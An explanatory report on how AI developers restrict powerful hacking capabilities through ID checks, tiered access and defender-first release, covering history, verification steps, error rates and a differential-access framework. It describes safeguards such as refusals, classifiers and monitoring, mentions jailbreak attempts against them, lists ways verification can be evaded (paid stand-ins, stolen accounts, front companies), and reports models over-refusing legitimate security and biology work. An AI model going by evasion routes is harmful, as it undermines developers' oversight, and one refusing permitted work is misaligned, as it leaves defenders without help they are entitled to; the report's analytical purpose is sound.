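# Identity verification, tiered access and defender-first release of powerful AI capabilities

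## Why AI developers limit powerful capabilities by user

OpenAI and Anthropic let some customers do more with their AI models than others, most visibly in computer security since early 2026. Ordinary customers get a model that declines the riskier kinds of hacking work, while customers who pass a check get one that will do more of it. The check may be identity verification, where a person shows a government ID and usually takes a selfie, or a review of the organization that owns the account. Some developers use tiered access, which sorts customers into levels, each with its own entry conditions and limits. In a defender-first release, the developer gives a new ability to people who protect computer systems before releasing it to everyone else.

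Behind all of these lies one worry, that a model good enough to protect a system is usually good enough to attack it.

### One flaw, two uses

Some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protection and harm. For example, the program a hospital uses to keep patient records might have a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that lets someone open a page without a password by sending a request in an unusual form. A capable AI model can read the code, find the mistake and explain it. The company that makes the program can use that explanation to write a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and send it to every hospital that uses the program. A criminal can use the same explanation to write an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw, and then copy the records or lock the hospital out of them.

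Letting a model find flaws but forbidding it to write exploits would block some ordinary security work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, explains that researchers who test a server's defenses may try to break into it to see what an attacker could do with a flaw. Developers also can't easily leave out hacking ability, because it comes with general skills that customers want. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program giving selected organizations early use of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, attributed that model's hacking skill to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

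AI models have also quickly become better at hacking. OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The following spring, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By November 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had written working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. Shao reports that this is more than five times as many exploits as in a July study with an earlier OpenAI model.

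### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A developer can set limits for each customer only if customers must go through the developer to use the model. Hosted models work this way. They run on the developer's computers, and people log in to use them through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer therefore knows which account sent each request, and can expand or restrict that account's access, monitor its use and shut it off. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run without logging in. The developer can't see how people use it, and users can train away its refusals.

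*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer that hosts a model lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Releasing part of the information is a poor substitute, because no part of it allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the final piece of code that makes it produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it for any purpose.

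Developers also cannot recall model files, and anyone who receives them can pass them on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) includes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only as a hosted model. Its weights leaked 12 days later. Shevlane considered ways to protect downloaded models, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that any retraining ruins them, and judged the effort "an uphill struggle".

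Checks on a hosted model's users can restrict access to an ability only until an open-weight model has it too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its program for vetted security workers in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. The company said it was getting its models to defenders first because it expected many providers to offer models with strong hacking skills soon, including open-weight models.

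### Refusals, classifiers and bans

The host of a model has three kinds of safeguards to stop it from helping with harmful requests, including trained refusals and safety classifiers. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, because the developer teaches it during training to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work in February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. A safety classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the risky ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added classifiers that check for requests about hacking, about biology and chemistry, and about copying the model's abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

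The remaining safeguard is for the developer to monitor how each customer uses the model over time and suspend accounts that break the rules. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to support this monitoring, partly because some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

Users can try to get around these limits with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, one that would work on all kinds of blocked requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours of attempts, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. The company thinks preventing such jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them.

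Even better classifiers would fail in some cases where no one tries to trick them. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", where the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code. Much software is public, so the hospital's security contractor and the thief may paste in the same file and type the same sentence. A classifier that reads only the text must treat them alike, so the developer has to choose between blocking the contractor and helping the thief.

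Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers strictly and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who uses the model for spreadsheets and essays. The share must be far higher for people whose job is looking for security flaws. In August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

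When the text of a request doesn't show its purpose, a developer can check who is asking. An identity check deters some thieves and gives the developer a person to hold responsible. It doesn't prove purpose, though, since a contractor may turn dishonest or a thief may use someone else's account. This is presumably why developers keep some limits on customers who have passed. In an example that OpenAI published in August 2026, GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version for vetted users, still refused to write a tool that bypasses Keychain, the password store on Apple's computers. OpenAI trained the later GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set for it, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

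### The release choices

A developer with a new model has roughly four options. The first is a general release, in which everyone, including attackers and defenders, gets the model on the same day and on the same terms. Publishing the weights is the most complete form of general release, but a hosted model can also be released this way. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early 2026, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests.

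Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that reroute some requests. More than 95% of sessions involve no rerouting, and in those the public gets practically the full strength of the model. The safeguards burden people with legitimate work in the blocked areas. Biologists were affected most at first, because Anthropic chose to reroute most requests about biology and chemistry until it could narrow the classifier.

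A restricted release goes only to chosen customers. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, followed in June by Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day as Fable 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies and left them on for everyone else. This is a fairly clear example of what policy writers call differential access, the attempt to give defenders more of a capability than attackers. The arrangement also lets the company sell a capability it would otherwise have to withhold, so a developer that explains it purely as caution may be leaving out a commercial motive.

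The last option is no release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, one level above the "high" rating its earlier models received under the company's safety rules. It delayed the model, Astra, as Axios reported. The delay lasted about a month. By 10 September OpenAI was releasing Astra broadly but holding back some of its security abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). So far, withholding a model has mostly been a temporary step before one of the other options.

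### From GPT-2 to structured access

Developers began holding back language models before any model could hack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. OpenAI called this staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the experiment, the gaps left time to study risks and benefits before the next size came out.

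Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model. Some thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported six months later. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies. OpenAI's partners used the delay to study the risks. At Cornell University, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not know of every threat. Caution may have prevented misuse, or the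 danger may never have been large, and nine months of monitoring could hardly show which.

The release of GPT-2 did not limit access by user, because each version became available to everyone at once. Shevlane did not count it as structured access, the 2022 paper's name for a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The small versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from altering them. Structured access needs controls on use, which govern who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, which prevent people from removing the controls on use. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own servers and only to approved users. The paper's comparison from outside AI was a laboratory that prints DNA to order and screens each order first. The paper already suggests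 different tiers of access for different types of users.

It also responds to the complaint that hosting gives too much power to the companies that do it. Shevlane argues that a free download lets people use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that wide availability often helps those who are already strong. Selling handcuffs to the public, for example, does not give the public the power to make arrests. People would get a real say only through rules set by governments or independent bodies. Such rules were slow to come. In June 2026 the companies were still deciding who got the strongest security models, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* observed.

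*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's handling of that model with the GPT-2 affair and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, while allowing that the caution may be justified. Anthropic's case for caution was stronger in one respect, because software makers could examine actual flaws in their products in 2026, whereas the harm from GPT-2 was only a forecast in 2019. The makers had already issued patches for the examples Anthropic described in detail.

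### Chronology, April 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID to unlock its most advanced models, according to Singh (2025), *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. This first check had little to do with hacking in particular, but a year later the company was limiting access to hacking capabilities specifically. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was by then focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it previewed another security model (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026), and in June it let security vendors build its vetted access into products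 for their own customers (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, started with a list of partners and in June 2026 added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). In October it moved closer to OpenAI's approach by letting security professionals apply for three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

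| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI introduces organization verification with a government-issued ID | Singh |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI reports the jump from 27% to 76% on hacking challenges | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
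| 14 April 2026 | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users | Axios |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing | Yeni Şafak |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group | Anthropic |
| After 9 June 2026 | Anthropic suspends access to both models and later restores it | Anthropic |
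| 22 June 2026 | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5-Cyber and opens a partner program for security vendors | Axios |
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI delays Astra because of its hacking ability | Axios |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders | Axios |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra broadly, with limits on its security abilities | Campus Technology |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes from one access level to three | Anthropic |
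| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers | Shao |

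## Checking identities and organizations

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave most of the checking to Persona Identities, a company that examines documents and faces for other businesses. The process resembles the know-your-customer (KYC) check that banks run before opening an account. The developer learns the customer's name, and often their employer, but still has to guess what the customer intends to do.

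### What each step establishes

A contractor who tests a hospital's servers and wants a model that will help must first show an identity document. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards and residence permits among the accepted documents. It rules out photocopies, screenshots and scans, so the contractor has to photograph the physical document during the check. Persona then compares the details on it with official databases, according to a description of its process that a developer copied into *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum. A pass makes it likely that the document is genuine and that the person named on it exists, but it doesn't show who is holding the document, since a thief can photograph a stolen one.

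The selfie catches most stolen cards. Software compares the applicant's face with the portrait on the card and looks for signs of a live person rather than a photo held up to the camera. A match ties the face to the document but can't rule out a willing stand-in. *We need to talk about org verification* (2025), a long complaint on the same forum, points out that an adversary could pay other people to go through the check.

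A passport also doesn't show where its owner works. If the contractor applies for the hospital or for a security firm, OpenAI may ask for evidence that the contractor is authorized to complete the check for that organization. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, when a company applies to the security program, OpenAI's partner Persona emails the request to the contact on the application form. A response shows that someone with access to that mailbox took part, which is weaker evidence than a face match.

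Reviewers check that an organization exists by comparing the legal name, address and tax or registration number it supplies with official registers. Writers on export controls have examined the limits of this check more closely than AI developers have, at least in public. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends comparing a buyer's declared business with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements, but warns that sophisticated actors could set up or buy front companies whose declared business would justify the purchase. A criminal group could presumably do the same with a small security-testing firm, which needs little more than a registration and a website.

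Risk screening compares the applicant with lists of people and companies under sanctions. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI used Persona to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, well before it asked anyone for an ID. A clean result means only that the applicant's details don't resemble any entry on the lists, and most criminals aren't listed.

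Finally, the developer has to attach the result to an account. OpenAI's approval applies to a specific account, organization or workspace and doesn't necessarily carry over to another. After that, the developer checks the login, so whoever controls the login gets the access. When OpenAI's check was new, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, raised this objection in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. Litan said that criminals "hijack the credential" on a machine that is already logging in, and that companies should also watch for abnormal behavior.

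A contractor who passes every step has given OpenAI a name, face, firm and account, but one who plans to sell what the model finds can submit equally genuine documents. Developers therefore also make their own assessment of applicants. After Persona finishes checking a company that has applied to the security program, OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and the factors it lists include the intended use and the risk. OpenAI decides who counts as a defender partly from what applicants write about themselves, because documents cannot confirm what they plan to do.

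### OpenAI's organization verification since 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 requirement for API customers was called Verified Organization. Customers needed an ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organizations might not qualify.

OpenAI soon required the check for particular features. When it released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini that month, customers in its three lowest usage tiers could not use them through the API without verifying, according to the developer who started *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Customers in the top two tiers could use the models, but until they verified they got no reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of how a model reached its answer, and could not stream o3's answers, meaning receive them word by word. *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, another forum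 thread, quotes OpenAI help text that describes much the same rules. OpenAI also required at least some customers to verify for an image generator and, later, for GPT-5 models.

The 90-day rule caused problems for people with more than one legitimate account. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer who had already verified a personal account found that the same ID would not work for the business account, which was the one they needed. The advice in the thread was to find another ID or wait out the 90 days. In a small company, the first option means asking a colleague to submit a passport for an account they may not control.

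OpenAI now separates business verification, which relies on company records, from identity verification, which relies on a person's ID. A product may require either or both; advertisers, for instance, need only business verification. A person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify several. This looks stricter than the 2025 rule, which let the same ID be used again after 90 days, an interval that is absent from the current rules.

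OpenAI also refuses digital IDs, including the driver's licenses that some governments now issue on phones. It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a picture of a screen is easier to fake than a picture of a plastic card with holograms.

OpenAI staff cannot override a verification result, and the company gives no further details about a decision. Applicants can retry or appeal only if the notice they receive offers it. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers checks on ordinary users, adds that the company makes no exceptions. People who fail organization verification keep the access they already had, so a wrong refusal blocks them only from the newer model or feature.

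### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began limited ID verification in April 2026, a year after OpenAI, and widened it in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. Biometric Update noted that the new policy largely doesn't define the "certain circumstances" in which users may face a document check. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told reporters that the change concerned a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

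Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a broader use of identity checks. The company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine platform integrity checks. A selfie can therefore help one customer get additional access and help another, whom Anthropic already suspects, keep an ordinary account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
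|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a person | Physical government ID, and a selfie on request | Physical government ID, and a live selfie in some cases |
| Evidence from an organization | Legal name, address, official identifier, business documents, proof of authority on request | Legal name, address and registration number, plus one person's ID |
| Digital IDs | Not valid | Not valid |
| After a failed check | Retry or appeal only if the notice offers one; no override, no explanation | Several attempts, then a help form |
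| Storage | Persona holds the data; OpenAI keeps it up to a year, according to Persona | Persona holds the images; Anthropic sets the rules and can view the records |

The two companies use the same supplier and ask for nearly the same evidence. They differ most in what happens when someone fails the check. Anthropic promises that a person will "take a look" after someone has used up all attempts, and it has a separate appeals process for banned accounts.

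### Hardware keys for Daybreak members

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted security workers, under the name Daybreak. Individual members must pass the ID check and protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the ID check, which connects a real person to the account, from the key, which protects it at every later login.

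The key replaces a password with a pair of linked numbers. One stays secret inside the device, and OpenAI stores the other. At login, OpenAI sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the secret number, and OpenAI checks the signature with the number it stores. The secret number never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't steal it.

A similar credential, usually called a passkey, can also be stored on a phone or in a password manager, but Daybreak doesn't accept these because they may sync to other devices. According to OpenAI, a member's secret number must be impossible to copy off the key, and the key must be able to provide a signed statement of its model when the member registers it. Members also need a backup sign-in method. These rules make it hard to steal an approved account or share it with many people at once, but a member can still lend the key to someone or do the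 work for them.

OpenAI has moved the deadline more than once. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* quotes an announcement that required members using the most permissive models to comply from 1 June 2026. By July the date for individual members was 1 September, and an August version of OpenAI's help page still gave that date. The newest version gives 1 October. Companies have the easier option of attesting that their own login system resists phishing.

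Besides paying for a key, individuals risk delays and loss of access. A member who switches off the security setting can lose approval and must then repeat the ID check, with no guarantee of regaining it. Someone who loses every key but has saved a recovery code waits 48 hours to recover the account. Someone who has lost the recovery codes too may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot reset it.

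### A worked example of errors

As a matter of arithmetic, even a good check refuses many honest people. The numbers here are hypothetical because neither company publishes its error rates.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
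| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

Among those approved, 10 in 9,415 are malicious, or about 0.1%, which is roughly a tenth of the share among all applicants. Among those refused, 495 in 585 are honest, or about 85%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully call the check effective even if most of the people complaining about it on a forum were innocent.

As attackers become rarer, honest people make up a larger share of those refused. If only 0.1% of applicants were malicious, the check would stop 9 attackers and refuse about 500 honest people, so 98% of refusals would be mistakes. Persona's watchlist checks seem to follow this pattern. In an email that the security researcher Celeste later published, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that more than 99% of matches were false and that 20 entries on the lists caused more than 40% of the false matches. Persona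 compares only a few details, such as name, birthdate and country, and real sanctions targets are very rare among ordinary customers.

Allowing retries helps both honest applicants and attackers. If everyone got three independent attempts, about 1 honest person would stay refused instead of 495, and 27 attackers would get through instead of 10. Real attempts aren't independent, because an honest applicant with an unsupported passport fails every time, and an attacker learns something from each failure. Still, the calculation suggests why a developer might limit attempts, and how much that hurts honest people.

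The table treats all attackers alike, which is probably its least realistic feature. The 10 who get through are likely to be the careful ones, with genuine documents or a paid stand-in. Blocking 90% of the attackers may therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm, so developers have to keep monitoring the accounts they approve.

### Denials without explanations

The complaints began soon after the April 2025 launch, and many were about technical failures. One developer's first attempt failed because the photo of the license was blurry, and every later attempt led to the same expired link. Persona's support staff sent people back to OpenAI, and several posters said OpenAI's chatbot didn't help.

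Other developers objected to unexplained decisions. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* (2025), a Californian who signs as Mike L reports that Persona confirmed the ID on 8 August 2025 and that OpenAI then denied access without giving a reason or allowing a retry. According to the list of related topics under Kazza's post, *I have same problem here*, two help threads about failed verification had 98 replies in total by the end of that month. Forums attract people with problems, so such counts show that failures weren't isolated, but not how common they were.

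OpenAI can deny an applicant who passed Persona's check without contradicting Persona. Persona checks whether the ID is genuine and belongs to the applicant. OpenAI decides whether the applicant qualifies, which can depend on location, age, the organization or a risk flag. Mike L had proved an identity but was refused, possibly for a reason unrelated to identity. OpenAI hasn't explained why it keeps its reasons for denials private. Presumably it doesn't want attackers to learn which step caught them, though that worry hardly applies to an expired passport or an unsupported country.

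In 2026, a member of the security program who had held access since April reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that their work account was not eligible for the new security setting. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. The member created one and completed Persona's check, but got a message that the identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible.

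Another poster in that thread recorded the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers. The traffic showed the account as eligible before the check, and as eligible with a failed verification afterward. The poster acknowledged that Persona's message "You've completed the form" might not mean approval, and asked OpenAI only to confirm that its stored result matched Persona's. Support staff replied several times that they could not override results, which did not address the request.

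OpenAI has made at least one error of this general kind. It reports on its Daybreak help page that there was a technical issue in the verification process. It then removed access from the affected individual members and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. Applicants can't tell a fault like that from a considered refusal, and neither can support staff who see only the result. An appeal to someone who can compare the two records would presumably catch such faults without revealing how the screening works.

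Anthropic's users have complained too, including Russian passport holders who lost their accounts right after the identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause.

### Misuse or copying

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was using organization verification because a "small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules. It said the check would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models open to everyone else. The company had recently announced that it was removing accounts from China and North Korea that it believed people were using for surveillance and influence operations.

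Many developers didn't believe OpenAI's explanation for the ID check, or thought it was incomplete. A few months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that people thought to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. *We need to talk about org verification* argues that the ID check is a response to DeepSeek, meant to stop rivals from training their own models on OpenAI's outputs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* (2025) also listed deterring intellectual-property theft among the aims.

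The strongest evidence for the developers' view is that OpenAI's biggest API customers could use o3 without showing an ID but could not see summaries of its reasoning. Those summaries would be of little extra use to a scammer writing fake messages, but could be very useful to a company trying to teach its own model to reason. However, smaller customers could not use o3 at all without verifying, which fits a concern about misuse as well as one about copying. OpenAI has probably had both concerns.

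According to the same complaint, the check probably wouldn't stop a determined rival, who could complete it, pay others to complete it or use stolen accounts. This objection applies about equally to the check as a defense against misuse. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more favorable in IT Brew's report, comparing the check to the identity rules that cryptocurrency exchanges follow to combat money laundering. Such rules don't stop everyone, but they give investigators a name to start from.

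The question of motive matters less for the 2026 security programs, because they help members with tasks such as writing exploits, and giving that help to the wrong person is clearly dangerous.

### The exposed Persona code

An identity check that collects images of passports and faces creates a new risk, because somebody has to store them. On 16 February 2026, three security researchers published a post about code they had found on a web address that the company Persona had set up for US government work. They had found 2,456 source maps, which are files that turn the compressed code a browser downloads back into the readable version that programmers wrote.

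Persona confirmed the exposure. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), the company's director of security, attributed it to an unclear policy on test systems and said Persona took the address down within an hour of learning about it. Harris also said that the files contained no customer data, passwords or keys, and that anyone using Persona's website already downloads the same code in compressed form. The researchers did not claim to have found anyone's ID. They and Persona agree that the code included many features, including facial comparison with politicians and other public figures, and tools for filing reports to financial-crime agencies.

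The researchers and Song disagreed about what the software's features meant for a person verifying a ChatGPT account. The researchers counted 269 separate checks. According to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, Song replied that these were options for different clients, and that an employer's background check needs far more of them than an age check. This is plausible, because companies often ship one program and switch features on for each customer, but an outsider can't see which checks are on for OpenAI.

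In *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026), Celeste, one of the researchers, published ten emails exchanged with Song and sorted the claims by whether outsiders could check them. Public security-certificate records show that a Persona address named openai-watchlistdb had been running since November 2023, some 18 months before OpenAI told users about ID checks. Celeste could not verify the rest. Song wrote that the service compares only name, birthdate and country with sanctions lists, stores nothing and contains no code for processing faces, and that no data from OpenAI's users goes to the financial-crime agencies through Persona. Song backed the emails with a signed statement, which Celeste considered valuable because any false claim would now be on record.

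The most alarming suggestion was a link to the US immigration agency ICE, which arose because part of the web address, "onyx", matched the name of a surveillance product ICE had used. Harris said an engineer had named the test system after a Pokémon. Celeste couldn't confirm that, but the exposed files contained no reference to ICE.

By Celeste's count, Persona had fully answered 6 of the researchers' 18 questions. The open ones included whether police can get the data of people who fail a check and what makes the software mark a face as suspicious. Such questions affect ordinary applicants more than the source maps did.

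The exposed code didn't leak anyone's passport, but IDs have leaked from a similar arrangement. In 2025 hackers broke into a company that handled customer support for Discord, a chat service, and got the government IDs of more than 70,000 users. Persona's chief executive says no client may keep data for more than three years, and that OpenAI's limit is one year. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Users have to trust these statements, as they would a bank's, but banks are regulated much more closely. Under Anthropic's July policy the data can include a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to recognize a face. If a template is stolen, the person can't change their face the way they could replace a passport. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*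 (Constantin, 2026) notes that some US states may treat such templates as biometric information.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

The developer often needs to know only one fact about an applicant, such as whether they are an adult or hold a security qualification. Cryptographers have designed credentials that can prove a single fact and keep the applicant's other information private.

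A professional body might check a hospital's contractor once and issue a digital credential that lists a few facts: name, birthdate, certified tester, valid until 2028. The body signs the credential with a key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In a simple version, the body scrambles each fact separately with its own random number and signs the scrambled results. To prove the certification, the contractor's phone sends the AI developer the signed results, the "certified tester" fact and that fact's random number. The developer scrambles the fact again with the same number and checks that the result matches one of the signed results, without learning the name or birthdate.

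In this simple version, the contractor shows the same signed list everywhere, so two websites that compare records can tell they are dealing with the same person. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Each time, the phone creates a new proof that it holds a valid signature on a list containing "certified tester", without showing the list or the signature.

Developers also want to stop one person from opening fifty accounts, and want bans to last. A credential can do this without revealing a name, too. The phone combines a secret in the credential with the website's name to make a code that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site. The developer can then ban the code, but has no name to give the police if the contractor commits a crime. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a compromise for a related problem, the identity of AI agents that do business online.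 Its proposed credential would name a registered legal entity behind the agent. Investigators could later obtain the identity of the human responsible, but the other party to an ordinary deal would not see that person's identity.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this kind of check in its published instructions. Both require a physical card and reject mobile driver's licenses, which are among the most likely ways to carry such credentials. Persona doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since its description of a selfie check lists mobile licenses among the usable documents.

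Some services instead rely on the supplier's promise to pass on only the answer. Discord, for example, tells users that it receives only their age. This hides the person's identity from the website, but the supplier still sees the ID, and the Discord users whose IDs leaked had also trusted a supplier.

Proof of a single fact about an applicant would probably be enough for some of the features that OpenAI has put behind an ID check, such as streaming o3's answers. It would be harder to accept for a model that writes exploits, because the developer wants to know which firm the applicant works for and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and has to judge whether the planned work is really defensive.

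## Deciding who counts as a defender

An identity check can confirm that a contractor who tests a hospital's servers is a real person with a registered firm, but the AI developer still has to decide whether the work counts as defense and how much of the model's hacking ability it requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both use access tiers, but they set different boundaries between them and ask for different evidence.

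### The differential-access framework

A 2025 framework for differential access gives AI developers a method for making this choice. According to the framework, developers usually decide who gets a hacking ability by looking at the harm it could do, and seldom ask whether the people who protect important systems could use it safely. But attackers may get a similar ability anyway by using an open-weight model, stealing a model or building their own, and defenders who never had access will be unprepared. The framework's term for this gap is "offensive overhang".

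Under the framework, a developer works through six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do. The developer scores it from 0 to 6 on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, where 1 is the skill of a technical person without security training, 4 is that of an expert and 6 that of a well-resourced state. A model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5.
2. Set a goal. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" is still too vague. A developer that wants to catch flaws while programmers are writing the code would pick open-source programmers and the platforms they use. One that wants to clean up old code would pick researchers who examine many projects.
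3. Assess the possible defenders and select some.
4. Settle how open the access should be.
5. Plan the organizational side, such as early testing with partners and help for those who are slow to adopt the tool.
6. Build the technical controls, including login checks, limits on the model and monitoring.

The score in the first step is a proxy for risk, which is much harder to measure. Risk depends on how cheaply attackers could use the model, what resources defenders have and how much damage an attack could do.

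For the fourth step, the framework describes three approaches. "Promote access" suits lower-risk abilities, especially those that open-weight models already have. The developer spreads them as widely as it can, sometimes by publishing the model and sometimes by paying for defenders to use it. "Manage access" suits medium-risk abilities. The developer vets users and chooses what each one gets, but the heavy administration can delay honest defenders, and badly designed tiers may widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. "Deny by default" is for abilities that would, for example, let a small criminal group attack like a state. The developer admits only a few defenders and watches them closely, but the framework still recommends finding some defenders to help instead of locking the model away.

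#### Two tests and three types of defender

The third step assesses organizations on maturity and criticality. Maturity is the ability to use a powerful tool securely and well. It covers an organization's own security, its compliance with regulations and whether its staff can put a new AI tool to work. Criticality is how much others depend on the organization, either because much of the digital world runs on its products or because it runs an essential service. Everyone who gets advanced access should also meet a baseline that includes moderate security, no history of malicious behavior, a way to oversee how staff use the model and a record of resolving incidents.

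Keystone defenders, whose failures spread to others, do well on both tests. They include Microsoft; Apple, which has 2.35 billion active devices; and the security firm CrowdStrike, which serves about 60% of the Fortune 500. When attackers slipped malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing IT systems, 18,000 organizations suffered breaches.

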